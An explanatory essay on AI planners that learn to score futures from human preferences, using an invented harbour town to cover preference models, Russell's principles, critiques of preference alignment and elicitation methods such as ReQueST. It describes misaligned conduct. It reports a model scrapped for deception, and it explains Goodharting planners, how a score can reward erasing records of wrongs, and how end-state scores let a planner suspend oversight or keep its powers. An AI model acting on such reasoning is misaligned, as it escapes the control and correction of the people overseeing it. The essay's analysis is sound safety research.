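# Can an AI that plans by human preferences stay aligned with human interests?

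## How a planner that uses human preferences works

A planner that uses human preferences is an AI system made up of a world model, a preference model and a search procedure. The world model predicts what will follow from each possible course of action. The preference model, which many papers call a reward model, gives each predicted future a number for how much people would prefer it. The search procedure looks for the course of action whose predicted future has the highest number, and the planner then acts on the result.

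Planning software has long let users write their preferences as rules, with a penalty for each rule that a plan breaks. In newer systems, people instead compare examples of behaviour, and a learning algorithm finds a way of scoring behaviour that fits their answers. This method suits engineers who can recognise good behaviour but cannot put it into a formula. *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences* (Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues, 2025) gives this reason for learning a controller's objective from comparisons between pairs of trajectories, which are the paths a machine follows over time.

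### Once round the loop

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete planner of this kind for a car in a racing game. The researchers first trained the world model on recordings of earlier drives. One neural network compresses each picture of the track into a short list of numbers, and a second predicts the next list from the current one, the driver's action and a memory of what came before. A person drove for a few minutes inside this learned simulator, where a crash does no damage, and deliberately visited dangerous spots. The person then watched pairs of short clips from these drives and said whether each clip was safe and, if both were, which was better. The researchers trained the preference model on those answers.

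With both models in place, the car drives itself by repeating five steps:

1. The program proposes many sequences of steering, accelerating and braking for the next stretch of road.
2. The world model predicts where each sequence would take the car.
3. The preference model scores every step of each predicted drive, and the program adds up the scores.
4. The car carries out the first few actions of the sequence with the highest total and drops the rest.
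5. The camera supplies a new picture, and the program starts again from there.

Control engineers call this scheme model predictive control. Frequent replanning limits the damage from a poor prediction, because each new picture of the track replaces a prediction with an observation.

Planners differ in how many sequences they compare and in how they use the scores. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) studied simulated robots that compare 256 sequences of 20 steps before every movement. The robots average these sequences, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and carry out the first action of the average instead of simply taking the top sequence. The more sequences a planner compares, and the more heavily it weights the top ones, the harder it pushes towards the highest score. The engineer chooses this search strength.

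Errors in either the world model or the preference model can lead to bad plans. If the world model predicts that the car will hold a bend where it will actually slide, no preference model can correct the mistake. A more accurate world model can't correct a faulty preference model either, and if driving on grass is scored too highly, it takes the car onto the grass more reliably. Bakshi and Bose separated the two kinds of error by giving most of their planners the true simulator instead of a learned world model, so every failure in those runs came from the score.

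### A harbour town with one riverbank

An invented harbour town has a free stretch of riverbank, where the council can build either a larger port or a park, but not both. A planner forecasts what the town will be like in twenty years under each plan. Trade and public money are hard to predict, so its world model gives two possible futures for each plan, with a probability for each. The last column of the table shows each future's utility for one resident. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for a person, here on a scale from 0 to 10.

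| Plan | The town in twenty years | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger port | Trade has grown and the quays are busy | 0.6 | 9 |
| Larger port | Trade has stalled and the quays are half empty | 0.4 | 2 |
| Riverside park | The park is well kept and full of people | 0.9 | 7 |
| Riverside park | Money for upkeep has run out | 0.1 | 4 |

The planner calculates each plan's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible future by its probability and adding the results. The port has an expected utility of 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.2, and the park has 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 4 = 6.7. The planner therefore recommends the park, even though the busy port is the best single future in the table.

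The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *If We Succeed* (2022), traces this way of choosing to the seventeenth century, when Antoine Arnauld proposed averaging the values of possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Daniel Bernoulli later proposed averaging utility instead of money. In the twentieth century, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions that a rational person's preferences should meet. One is transitivity, which means that a resident who prefers the park to the port, and the port to an empty riverbank, must also prefer the park to the empty riverbank. Anyone whose preferences meet all the conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. Russell therefore describes human objectives as "preferences among lotteries over complete futures". Each plan in the table is a small lottery of this sort.

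The loop runs more slowly in a town than on a racetrack. The council might carry out one year of works, count ships and visitors, and have the planner forecast again before the next stage. A car can correct its steering a moment later, but some of the town's early steps are hard to reverse. For example, the town loses its old riverbank when it dredges the river.

### From answers to scores

Few residents could fill in the last column of the table, but most could say which of two forecasts they would rather have. To infer utilities from these comparisons, the planner must assume something about how people choose. People make mistakes, so the simplest assumption, that they always pick the better option, can mislead the planner. In Russell's example, a machine that assumed perfect choice would conclude that a chess player who blundered and lost had preferred to lose.

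The usual assumption is the noisy-choice model, also called the Boltzmann model or, for choices between two options, the Bradley–Terry model. People choose the better option more often the larger its advantage:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(A) − u(B))))

Here P(A over B) is the probability that a person prefers A to B, u(A) and u(B) are the utilities of the two options for that person, and exp is the exponential function. β measures how closely the person's answers follow the utilities. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) gives each person a separate β and calls it the rationality parameter, or inverse temperature.

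In the harbour town the park leads the port by 6.7 − 6.2 = 0.5. With β at 0, the resident chooses at random and picks the park half the time. With β at 1, the resident picks the park about 62 times in 100, and with β at 4, about 88. As β grows without limit, the resident always picks the better plan. A larger lead also makes the resident more likely to pick the better plan. The busy port leads the well-kept park by 2, so with β at 1 the resident picks the busy port about 88 times in 100.

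*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives this curve from the premise that a person's choices fall short of the best option by some small amount on average. When there are several options, many patterns of choice fit that premise. The noisy-choice model is the one with maximum entropy, which means that it adds no further assumption about the person. A larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller β. In the town, a resident with β at 4 picks the worse plan 12 times in 100 and so loses 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.06 of utility on average, while a resident with β at 1 loses about 0.19.

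Learning uses the formula in reverse, to estimate utilities from choices. Suppose the resident prefers the park in 62 of 100 comparisons. With β at 1, the lead in utility that makes this result most likely is the natural logarithm of 62/38, or about 0.49, close to the true 0.5. The racing car's preference model learns in the same way from many different clips. It scores each step of a clip, and the sum of those scores is used as the clip's utility. Training adjusts the network until the probabilities from the formula fit the answers as closely as possible.

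The formula contains only the product of β and the lead, so the answers can't determine either one separately. A lead of 0.5 with β at 4 and a lead of 2 with β at 1 both predict 88 answers in 100, and more comparisons won't distinguish the two cases. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), researchers commonly set β to 1; estimating it requires a calibration task whose rewards they already know. A learned score therefore has no natural unit. It has no natural zero either, since adding 3 to every utility changes no answer. This does no harm while the planner serves one resident, whose ranking of the plans stays the same, but it becomes a problem when the planner has to add up the scores of many residents.

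The model also treats every departure from the best choice as the same kind of noise. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that noise does not capture all the ways people fail to choose well.

### Russell's three principles

The best-known proposal for a machine that serves human preferences comes from Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). He put it in the form of three principles, which Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) compared to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics:

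1. The machine's only objective is to bring about what people prefer, as fully as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what people prefer.
3. The ultimate source of information about what people prefer is their behaviour.

An earlier version, in slides hosted by the Future of Life Institute (2017), uses "values" instead of "preferences". "Preferences" is the broader word, since it covers a liking for river views as well as a moral conviction.

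The first principle changes the aim of AI research, which has mostly counted a machine as intelligent when its actions can be expected to achieve its own objectives. In BBC Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us*, Russell proposes instead to call machines beneficial when their actions can be expected to achieve our objectives.

The second principle distinguishes Russell's machine from the racing car. The car's preference model stops learning before the first real drive, and the search then treats its scores as exact. Russell wants the machine to stay uncertain about the objective while it acts. He concedes that this uncertainty would make no practical difference if it could never be resolved, since the machine could average over the possibilities and plan as before. But people keep supplying evidence about the objective, and a machine that plans with a fixed average has no reason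 to wait for that evidence or ask for it. In the formal version of this idea, the assistance game, the person and the machine are partners with one shared goal that only the person knows at the start.

In the third principle, Russell's definition of behaviour includes choices, inaction, commands, requests, permissions, artefacts and social structures. In the harbour town, the evidence of people's preferences could include petitions, the paths people have worn along the bank, and the fact that nobody has ever moved the old fish market.

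### Planners and chatbots in 2026

The harbour planner is a long way from anything in this literature. The planners that researchers have built from human comparisons steer cars, arms and other machines over short stretches of time, mostly in simulation. They come in several kinds:

- Some, such as the racing car, learn both the world model and the preference model.
- Others learn only the score. Krupa and colleagues train a model to estimate how likely people are to prefer one trajectory to another, and a standard controller then uses that model directly as its objective. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) continues this line of work.
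- A simpler design samples several possible actions and carries out the one that a learned scorer rates highest. Bakshi and Bose describe its use with robot foundation models, which are large networks trained for many tasks.

A robot can plan with a learned world model without using human preferences. The robot controllers in *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) do this, predicting a reward that comes from the task rather than from people's comparisons.

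Chatbots are the most familiar systems that developers train on preferences, but they work differently from this kind of planner. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the noisy-choice model as the standard assumption in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used to train them, too. People compare pairs of answers, a preference model learns to score answers, and training then adjusts the chatbot to produce high-scoring ones. Once trained, the chatbot can answer without using the preference model or predicting what its words will lead to. Newer chatbots reason at length before they answer, which gives them room to plan, but RLHF does not require them to compare futures by a learned score.

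The two kinds of system still share some mathematics. The weighted average that Bakshi and Bose's robots use is the solution to the same trade-off as in RLHF, which rewards high scores and penalises large departures from the system's starting behaviour. Findings about one kind are therefore worth checking in the other, but they may not hold there, because a robot planner searches afresh at every step and typically learns from only hundreds or thousands of comparisons.

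### Three questions in the word "aligned"

Russell now regrets the term "alignment", which he says he first used in 2014. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report of an interview with him, he thinks it leads people to expect a machine that knows exactly what they want, which he calls unattainable. The term also conflates three questions that can have different answers: whether the score matches what people want, whether what they want matches their interests, meaning what is good for them, and whether the system acts on the score.

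Bakshi and Bose's experiment with a drawer shows how the score can fail. They trained a preference model on 300 comparisons by one of the two authors, and it agreed with 97% of the answers held back for testing. The robot arm started with a copied behaviour that opened the drawer in every run. When the planner searched hard for high scores, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. Agreement with people's answers about recorded clips did not ensure that the model correctly ranked the futures the planner proposed and had to choose among.

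A score can also reflect what people want accurately and still lead to a plan that is bad for them. In ERR Novaator's *TI pioneer*, an Estonian interview, Russell says that training has taught chatbots to please users and give the answers users expect, even false ones. If users prefer such answers, the preference model has learned their preference correctly. Similarly, a resident of the harbour town might choose the park for its view and later wish for the jobs that a larger port would have brought.

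Whether the system acts on its score depends on the design. An explicit planner computes a score for each plan and uses it to choose an action, so an engineer can compare the highest-scoring plan with what the machine did. A chatbot carries only the effects of past scoring, and those effects may differ from what the score rewarded. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reports that OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed it to be deceptive and otherwise misaligned. A developer can't identify the cause from deception in a test alone. The training score may have rewarded deceptive answers, in which case the score needs repair, or the model may have come to pursue something that the score never measured, in which case a better score alone may not help.

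## Deciding what the planner should score

The harbour planner recommended the park because one resident's utilities favoured it, and it scored only what the town would be like in twenty years. Its designers could instead have scored what the resident does, what she says, what she would say if she knew more, or what is good for her. They could also have scored what happens during the twenty years instead of the state of the town at the end. Designers have to make these choices before they know which data to collect, so they can't settle them by collecting more.

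### One resident, four scores

A shopkeeper in the harbour town lives near the river and wants the port. She assumes the risk of a serious flood over the next twenty years will stay at 10% under either plan. She is right about the park, but the port needs a deeper channel that would let storm tides farther upriver, raising the true risk to 40%. She assigns a utility of 8 to a dry home near a busy port, 6 to a dry home near a park, and 0 to a flooded home.

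| | Larger port | Riverside park |
|---|---|---|
| With the flood risk she assumes | 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 | 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 |
| With the true flood risk | 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 | 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 |

She wants the port only because she is wrong about the flood risk. The plan the planner picks for her depends on which of her preferences it scores.

**Choices.** Economists call the preferences people show through their actions revealed preferences. The shopkeeper walks along the riverbank every evening and rarely goes near the docks, so a planner that learned from her choices would favour the park. The park is the better plan for her, but the planner would have found it by luck, because the riverbank may simply be her way home. Li (2026) warns in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that circumstances can limit what people do, or that people may be giving up one value for another, and that a training dataset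 may record neither.

**Stated wishes.** At the council meeting the shopkeeper asks for the port. A planner that scores her stated wish builds it and leaves her with four times the flood risk she expected. Her answer also depends on which question she is asked. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* separates preferences about a person's own welfare from preferences about what is best all things considered, which take law and morality into account. In its example, most users say they would personally enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted short stories. Their answer doesn't show the developer whether it would be right to offer one.

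**Informed wishes.** If the shopkeeper knew the true risk, she would prefer the park by 5.4 to 4.8. Li calls the preferences people would have if they were rational and informed "ideal preferences". The council can easily find out the shopkeeper's by showing her the flood map and asking again. It can also use her second answer to check any prediction the planner made about her.

A planner could instead score her **welfare**, meaning what is good for her, whether or not she would choose it. In this example, that also favours the park. But suppose she has a nephew who needs work at the docks, and his job is worth 1 to her whether or not her home floods. The port is then worth 5.8 to her and the park 5.4, so she would choose the port even after seeing the flood map. A planner that scored only her own welfare would still choose the park, overruling a sacrifice she was willing to make.

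Welfare can also be the better guide. People adapt their wishes to what is available, as Li notes, citing the economist Amartya Sen. A resident who grew up without any public green space may not miss it, and no flood map or budget forecast would change her mind. A welfare score could still count a park as good for her, but then somebody else has to decide what is good for her, and her disagreement no longer counts as evidence of a mistake.

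Informed wishes are the best of the four options when people's preferences rest on errors of fact, because people can confirm those wishes. They are much harder to use when the planner has to predict how people would change on reflection.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed the fullest version of informed wishes as the objective of what he called Friendly AI. The entry *coherent extrapolated volition* on LessWrong, a discussion site about AI and rationality, describes the procedure. An AI would predict what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up together for longer and were "more the people we wished we were". It would repeat the prediction for humanity as a whole and look for the desires that converge.

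LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* explains "volition" with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He picks box A, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is box A and his volition is box B, so a helper who knows where the diamond is doesn't help him by handing him box A.

Like Fred, the shopkeeper has made a factual mistake. She wants a dry home and a lively town but has chosen the wrong way to get them. Correcting her requires only the first condition, that she knew more, and she can say afterwards whether the correction was right. The other conditions don't allow this check. For example, nobody can ask the shopkeeper what she would want if she were more the person she wished to be, so nobody can check the planner's prediction of it. If the planner guided her reflection, it might also cause her to want what it had predicted.

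People's desires also might not converge. Even after long reflection, half the town might still want the port and the other half the park, so the procedure would find no shared desire on the question the council has to decide. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* objects that nobody has a clear way to put such abstract principles into practice.

### The case against preferences as the target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and three co-authors (*Philosophical Studies*, November 2024), goes further. It argues that preferences are evidence of what people value but should not be a system's goal. The argument has three main steps.

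First, preferences leave out the reasons behind them. Suppose two residents each choose the park over the port in 62 of 100 comparisons. One likes the quiet, and the other likes to watch the ships from a bench. With β at 1, a preference model gives the park the same lead of about 0.5 for both. Then the council suggests a park with a concert stage. The first resident would hate it and the second wouldn't mind, but the planner can't predict this difference from the earlier comparisons.

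Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, lists possible causes of a single choice: a deep ethical commitment, a whim, conformity, a misunderstanding of the options, or an attempt to influence what the AI does later. The recorded choice is the same in every case, so Spizzirri concludes that no further behavioural data can resolve the ambiguity. This seems right if the data are more choices of the same kind, but too strong if they include people's answers to questions about their reasons. One question about floods would have exposed the shopkeeper's mistake. Spizzirri also relies on David Hume's point that facts alone never entail what anyone ought to do. That part of the objection holds even when people fully explain their choices.

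An engineer might reply that the planner can score the reasons too, with one number for quiet, one for jobs and one for flood safety, and then add them up with weights. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* raises two objections:

- Some values are hard to reduce to a measurable feature. To judge whether an action is helpful, for example, a system has to estimate what the other person is trying to achieve and then work out whether the action helped.
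- Adding up the numbers assumes that people can always trade one value against another at some rate.

In the paper's own model of human decisions, people evaluate the options by each value separately, then weigh the values against each other as far as they can, and then decide. The weighing may leave some pairs of options unranked.

### When values have no common measure

The second step of the argument is that people may not rank every pair of options. The paper's example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A person may think neither option is better without thinking they are equally good.

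This differs from a tie, and a small improvement shows how. Suppose a resident cannot say whether the port or the park is better. The council adds a bandstand to the park, which she likes. If the two plans had been tied, the bandstand would tip the balance:

u(port) = u(park) and u(park with bandstand) > u(park), so u(park with bandstand) > u(port)

But she still can't say which is better. Scoring each plan with a single number can't reproduce her answers, because any two numbers are either equal or unequal.

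The philosophical version of this view comes from Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy share no common scale. Spizzirri stresses that Berlin's claim is about the values themselves. If Berlin is right, better measurement will never find the correct weights, because there are none. His position is influential, but philosophers still dispute it.

Li reports two decision-making experiments by Cettolin and Riedl (2019) in which about half of the participants made choices inconsistent with standard models of rational preference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites the same work to show that people have incomplete preferences. Li concludes only that people who are uncertain may not act on their preferences consistently. Only the incomplete-preferences reading supports Berlin, but either reading is a problem for a planner that treats every choice as a noisy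 measurement of one underlying number.

### Whether rational agents must maximise expected utility

The third step of the argument is that rationality doesn't require a complete ranking. A ranking is complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone could accept the earlier points about people and still think that a well-built machine should have a complete ranking. The standard defence of this view appeals to von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, which include completeness as well as transitivity.

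The case for completeness rests on a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but leave the agent worse off. Suppose the council has approved the park with the bandstand and, like the resident, cannot compare either park with the port.

1. A developer offers to exchange the park with the bandstand for the port. The council does not think the port worse, so it accepts.
2. The developer then offers to exchange the port for the plain park. The council does not think the plain park worse than the port, so it accepts again.
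3. The council now has the plain park, which it likes less than the plan it started with.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses an argument of this type to defend completeness, then uses completeness to defend the other conditions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* replies, following the philosopher Elliott Thornley, that the council needs only one extra rule: never accept an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. The council gave up the park with the bandstand in the first trade, so it refuses the plain park in the second and keeps the port, which it never ranked below its starting point. Sami Petersen has since formalized the rule and shown that agents who follow it are safe from money pumps even with incomplete preferences.

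The reply refutes the claim that every agent with gaps in its preferences can be exploited, but it does not show that a capable AI system would keep such gaps. A system that can rewrite its own decision rule, or commit itself in advance, might have reasons to close them.

The paper adds that even if the money-pump argument succeeds, real systems have to approximate, because for a large class of utility functions no agent can work out in reasonable time which choices satisfy the conditions. It also points out that the conditions concern only how preferences fit together. A council that wanted to flood its poorest street could therefore meet all of them.

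### Norms for a role, and the need to choose

The paper therefore proposes aligning each AI system with the norms of its role, as negotiated by the people the system affects. It argues that developers already do something close to this. People who compare chatbot answers usually judge how helpful, harmless or truthful the answers are, rather than which answer they would like to receive themselves, so their comparisons are evidence about a standard.

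The paper sketches the standard for a general-purpose assistant. A good assistant does not assume it knows what a person wants, or apply a preference from one setting to another without good reason. When options are hard to compare, it helps the person make an informed choice and stays neutral about which is best. It respects the person's deeper values as well as their latest request, lets those values change without manipulating them, and refuses to help harm others.

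A harbour planner, for example, might have to publish its forecasts and might need a household's agreement before raising its flood risk. These norms handle the shopkeeper's case well. The planner would have to tell her about the 40% risk, and the port could not go ahead until she and her neighbours had agreed. The planner would not need to decide whether her stated wish or her welfare was her true interest.

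The norms may still permit both plans when the riverbank has room for only one. Spizzirri raises this objection to every scheme that keeps values separate. Such a scheme can leave a set of plans in which none beats another on every value, but the system must pick one when it acts. It can pick arbitrarily. It can also apply hidden weights, which brings back the common scale, or ask a person every time, which Spizzirri thinks is unworkable at scale. Written principles have the same problem because, in Spizzirri's view, an instruction to be helpful and harmless states a conflict without resolving it.

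The objection is sound, but its force depends on how often a system has to choose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* mentions one technique that gives each plan a range of utilities. Suppose the port's range is 5 to 8, the park's is 6 to 7, and a plan to leave the old wharf to decay has a range of 1 to 3. The planner can discard the wharf plan, because its highest value is below the lowest value of either alternative. The ranges of the port and the park overlap, so the planner passes both to the council. This can work for a town council that faces such a decision once in a generation, but a robot that compares 256 sequences before every movement can't stop to ask, so its designers have to supply a complete ranking.

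The paper concedes that a single score does little harm in narrow tasks, provided the system has no influence beyond the task. People buying groceries or planning a trip readily trade cost against quality or time against comfort.

A further danger arises if a system works in many roles, has a separate score for each, and adds the scores up over time. It then does better by steering people towards the roles in which high scores come easily, for instance by persuading a user to give it simpler instructions. The paper proposes that the system rank only histories that share the same sequence of roles. It would have no preference between histories whose sequences differ, so it would gain nothing by changing the sequence. Nobody yet knows how to build this at scale, according to the paper.

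### Two histories with the same ending

An end state is how the world is at one future moment, and a history is the whole course of events leading to it. Suppose the park needs an access road through a row of forty houses, and the town can clear the houses in two ways.

| | By consent | By force |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 3 | The council negotiates until all forty households accept new homes | Police empty the row in one weekend, and the council assigns new homes |
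| Year 4 | Work on the road starts | The road is already open |
| Year 20 | The park is well kept, and the families live in their new homes | The park is well kept, and the families live in their new homes |
| Utility of the end state | 7 | 7 |

A planner that scores only year 20 gives both histories a 7. If force leaves the town with even slightly more money in year 20, the planner prefers force. Most people would say it has missed the main difference between the two histories.

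The two towns might still differ in year 20, because the families would remember the police. The planner could lower the score for any resentment it finds that year, but this helps only as long as the traces last. A plan that moved the evicted families to another town would leave no resentment in the first one and would score 7 again. In general, if the score depends on finding records of past wrongs, plans that remove those records will score higher than plans that leave them.

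Many planners partly avoid the problem by scoring each step and adding up the results, as the racing car does. The weekend with the police then lowers the total, whatever the town looks like later. But a step-by-step score still misses wrongs that depend on earlier events. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives the example of promise-keeping. Suppose the council promises the forty families the first leases on the park's kiosks, then leases the kiosks to a restaurant chain in year 18. Viewed on its own, year 18 contains only an ordinary lease. The score can reflect the broken promise only if each year's description lists the promises still open, and an engineer has to think of including that list in advance.

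The planner could instead score each history as a whole. This allows any preference about the past but makes learning much harder, because a utility function over whole histories can make any behaviour look optimal, including doing nothing. The paper describes a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A sensible explanation is that the shopper likes apples more. But a function that gives 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases and 0 to everything else fits the evidence just as well, and it is useless for predicting the next purchase.

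Temporal logic and reward machines are workable compromises. Temporal logic lets an engineer write rules about order, such as "no household moves before it has signed". A reward machine tracks which stage events have reached and scores the next step accordingly, so demolition counts as a violation before the signatures and as progress after them. Both methods can express preferences about the course of events while keeping enough structure for a system to learn from behaviour, but they cover only the kinds of event that their designers build in or that the training examples contain.

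### Histories and the power to correct a planner

Some AI safety researchers see a more serious fault in end-state scores, which is that they work against correction. People can correct a planner if they can switch it off or change its goals without it resisting. Suppose the designers want the town to stay in charge, so they give a high score to every future in which an elected council governs in year 20. A plan that suspends the council in year 2 and restores it in year 19 still gets the high score, because the score doesn't depend on who governs in the years between. Scoring additional dates after the plan has finished doesn't help, because the council loses control while the plan is under way.

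These researchers want to keep goals about the future, since a planner without any would be of little use. They suggest scoring every plan twice, once for its results and once for how well the whole course of action fits the idea that people remain in control. A plan to disable the off-switch would do badly on the second score, so the planner would reject it. They present this as a direction for research. The planner would have to learn the idea of remaining in control from examples, and may fail to learn it well enough to apply it in situations unlike any of them. Critics add that a strong search might find plans that satisfy the learned idea while defeating its purpose.

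Other critics deny that the move to histories changes much. A preference over histories is still a preference about what happens in the world, and a planner can still gain by acquiring the means to satisfy it. It may even gain more than it would with a preference over end states. Suppose a planner can hand over its powers now, which leaves the riverbank empty, or keep them for three years and choose between two options each year. If it keeps them, it can bring about 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 different histories but only two end states, the port and the park. If it hands them over, there is one history and one end state. If we pick the planner's favourite at random, it must keep its powers to get that favourite in 2 cases out of 3 when choosing among end states, and in 8 out of 9 when choosing among histories.

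The calculation covers most possible scores, but designers do not pick scores at random. A score that heavily penalises any loss of control by the council is among the small share that favour handing over. The critics do show that scoring histories is not enough, and that the outcome depends on which histories score well. Early formal models of shutdown already assigned utilities to complete three-step histories and did not solve the problem.

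Another objection is that correctability concerns events that may never happen. The council wants to know that the planner would stop if ordered to. If the council never gives the order, an obedient planner and a disobedient one may act identically and earn the same score. Giving extra points for obeyed orders would not fix this, because the planner could then gain by provoking orders that it finds easy to obey. The designers would need to score what the planner would do across many possible situations, including ones its own plan never reaches.

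## Asking people which futures they prefer

Whichever score the harbour planner's designers choose, the preference model has to learn it from people. The designers could ask residents to rate forecasts, compare them, demonstrate good decisions, or talk about what they want.

| Way of asking | What a resident does | What it reveals | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Gives each forecast a number, or a label such as "good" or "unsafe" | How good one future is, and at what point it goes wrong | People use the same scale differently, so they need instructions |
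| Comparison | Picks the better of two forecasts | Which of the two is better | Each answer holds little information and no reasons |
| Demonstration | Makes the council's decisions in a simulated town | What the resident would do, including things nobody thought to ask about | It takes time, and it shows the resident's skill as well as her wishes |
| Open conversation | Explains to an interviewer what she wants | Reasons and factual mistakes | Designers must turn words into scores, and the interviewer can influence her |

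Comparisons are popular because almost anyone can make them, but they are easy to misread. If residents split evenly between the port and the park, a standard preference model scores the plans as about equally good. Xing (2026) points out in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that residents can also split evenly when the plans differ greatly in a way that takes effort to notice, such as a flood risk on page 40 of the forecast.

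In Xing's model, attention multiplies the difference in value between two options, so halving attention roughly quadruples the number of answers needed to tell which option is better. A council might therefore learn more from giving residents ten minutes with each pair of forecasts than from asking about more pairs. It could also record how long each answer takes. In data on perceptual judgements, Xing found that response times added information about the size of a difference beyond what the choices showed.

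### ReQueST and imagined futures

Some futures are too dangerous to bring about just to find out what people think of them, so Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) proposed asking about imagined ones in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. Their method, ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), starts with a world model trained on recorded behaviour. It uses this model to generate short sequences of events, and a user labels each step good, neutral or unsafe. Several neural networks learn to predict the labels, and their averaged predictions serve as the preference model. The cycle repeats until the user is satisfied, and the agent acts in the real environment only after that.

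The program composes four kinds of history:

- **Uncertain:** the networks disagree most about the labels, so an answer is likely to change the model.
- **Highest-scored:** the preference model rates the history as highly as possible.
- **Lowest-scored:** the model expects the history to be very bad. These queries supply examples of danger that ordinary behaviour rarely produces.
- **Novel:** the history differs as much as possible from those the user has already labelled.

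The highest-scored histories are included to catch the preference model's mistakes. A planner steers towards whatever its preference model scores highly, so an undeserved high score does more harm than an undeserved low one. Suppose the harbour model has learned from forecasts in which busier quays always came with better wages. Its highest-scored future might be a town where quays have replaced the houses. A resident who sees that forecast can reject it before the planner recommends anything like it.

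To compose a query, the program looks for the history τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Here J(τ) measures how well the history serves one of the four purposes, p(τ) is its probability according to the world model, and λ sets how much realism counts. If λ is too low, users may see histories that make no sense, such as a riverbank with the port and the park on the same ground. If it is too high, they see little that is new. The best setting varied by task. In a car-racing game, ReQueST did best when it kept strictly to histories the world model could produce, while in a simple navigation task it had to drop that restriction.

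In the navigation task, an agent crosses a square map to reach a goal and must avoid a trap. It trained in the corner far from the trap and was then tested from the opposite corner, with the trap in its way. Early on, the preference model's only examples of good positions were up and to the right of the start, and it wrongly gave its highest scores to positions even farther in that direction. The highest-scored queries exposed the error, and the user's labels corrected it. By the end, the model correctly classified every unsafe position, and the agent never entered the trap. Agents trained with the baselines, which queried the user only about positions visited in training, failed 75% of the time.

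This result is weaker evidence than it appears. The users were simulated by a program that looked up the correct label every time. The researchers also designed the task so that the baselines would rarely encounter the trap in training. When they tested the agents starting from the original corner, ReQueST did no better than the baselines. Leaving out only the highest-scored queries did not hurt ReQueST's results in the navigation task, but leaving out only the uncertain ones did. In the racing game, the lowest-scored queries mattered most. The case for showing people the highest-scored futures therefore rests more on the argument about planners than on these experiments.

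### A test with human raters

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced the simulated users with paid contractors in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. Their agent moves through a 3D arena and tries to eat three apples without falling off the edge. The researchers trained the world model on recordings of twenty contractors exploring the arena for a total of 160 hours. A contractor then watched clips generated by the world model and drew a curve for each, rating how good each moment was from −1 to 1. The first 500 clips followed random actions, and the next 200 were ones that the preference model scored very high or very low. Drawing the curves took ten hours, a sixteenth of the time spent exploring.

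The finished ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent trained by standard reinforcement learning ate all three, but fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned to stay on. Across arenas of different sizes, ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training, all caused by contractors' mistakes while exploring.

The researchers also tried the three labels from the original method instead of curves. The agent that used these labels barely managed to eat one apple, because only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten and the labels gave no credit for getting close. Curves do give that credit, but the contractors were following instructions to score each moment by the distance to the nearest apple. An agent maximising those scores would have stood beside an apple forever, so the researchers programmed a bonus for eating it. The experiment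 shows that people can supply usable scores for imagined clips. It is weaker evidence that the method can discover what people want, because the researchers had already decided what the agent should do.

The racing car that Kazantzidis and colleagues described in 2026 also learned from imagined clips, but from comparisons rather than curves. In both cases a person can judge a clip within seconds. Reddy and colleagues doubt that users could meaningfully judge an agent that manages a public transit system or a long course of drug treatment. A forecast of a town over twenty years is at least as hard to judge. Reddy and colleagues suggest combining ReQueST with methods that use AI to help people evaluate complex behaviour.

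### Answers that change from day to day

Designers who ask a person each question only once assume that the person would give the same answer tomorrow. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, given facts such as the years of life each would gain. In the larger of two studies, they analysed answers from 52 people who took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They asked six of the questions twice in every session, varying the order of the patients and facts.

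People chose the same patient about 99% of the time when one had a clear advantage, but departed from their own usual answer 12% to 14% of the time when the choice was contested. In the smaller study, with 19 people, the rate was about 10% on the one truly contested question. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10% to 18%.

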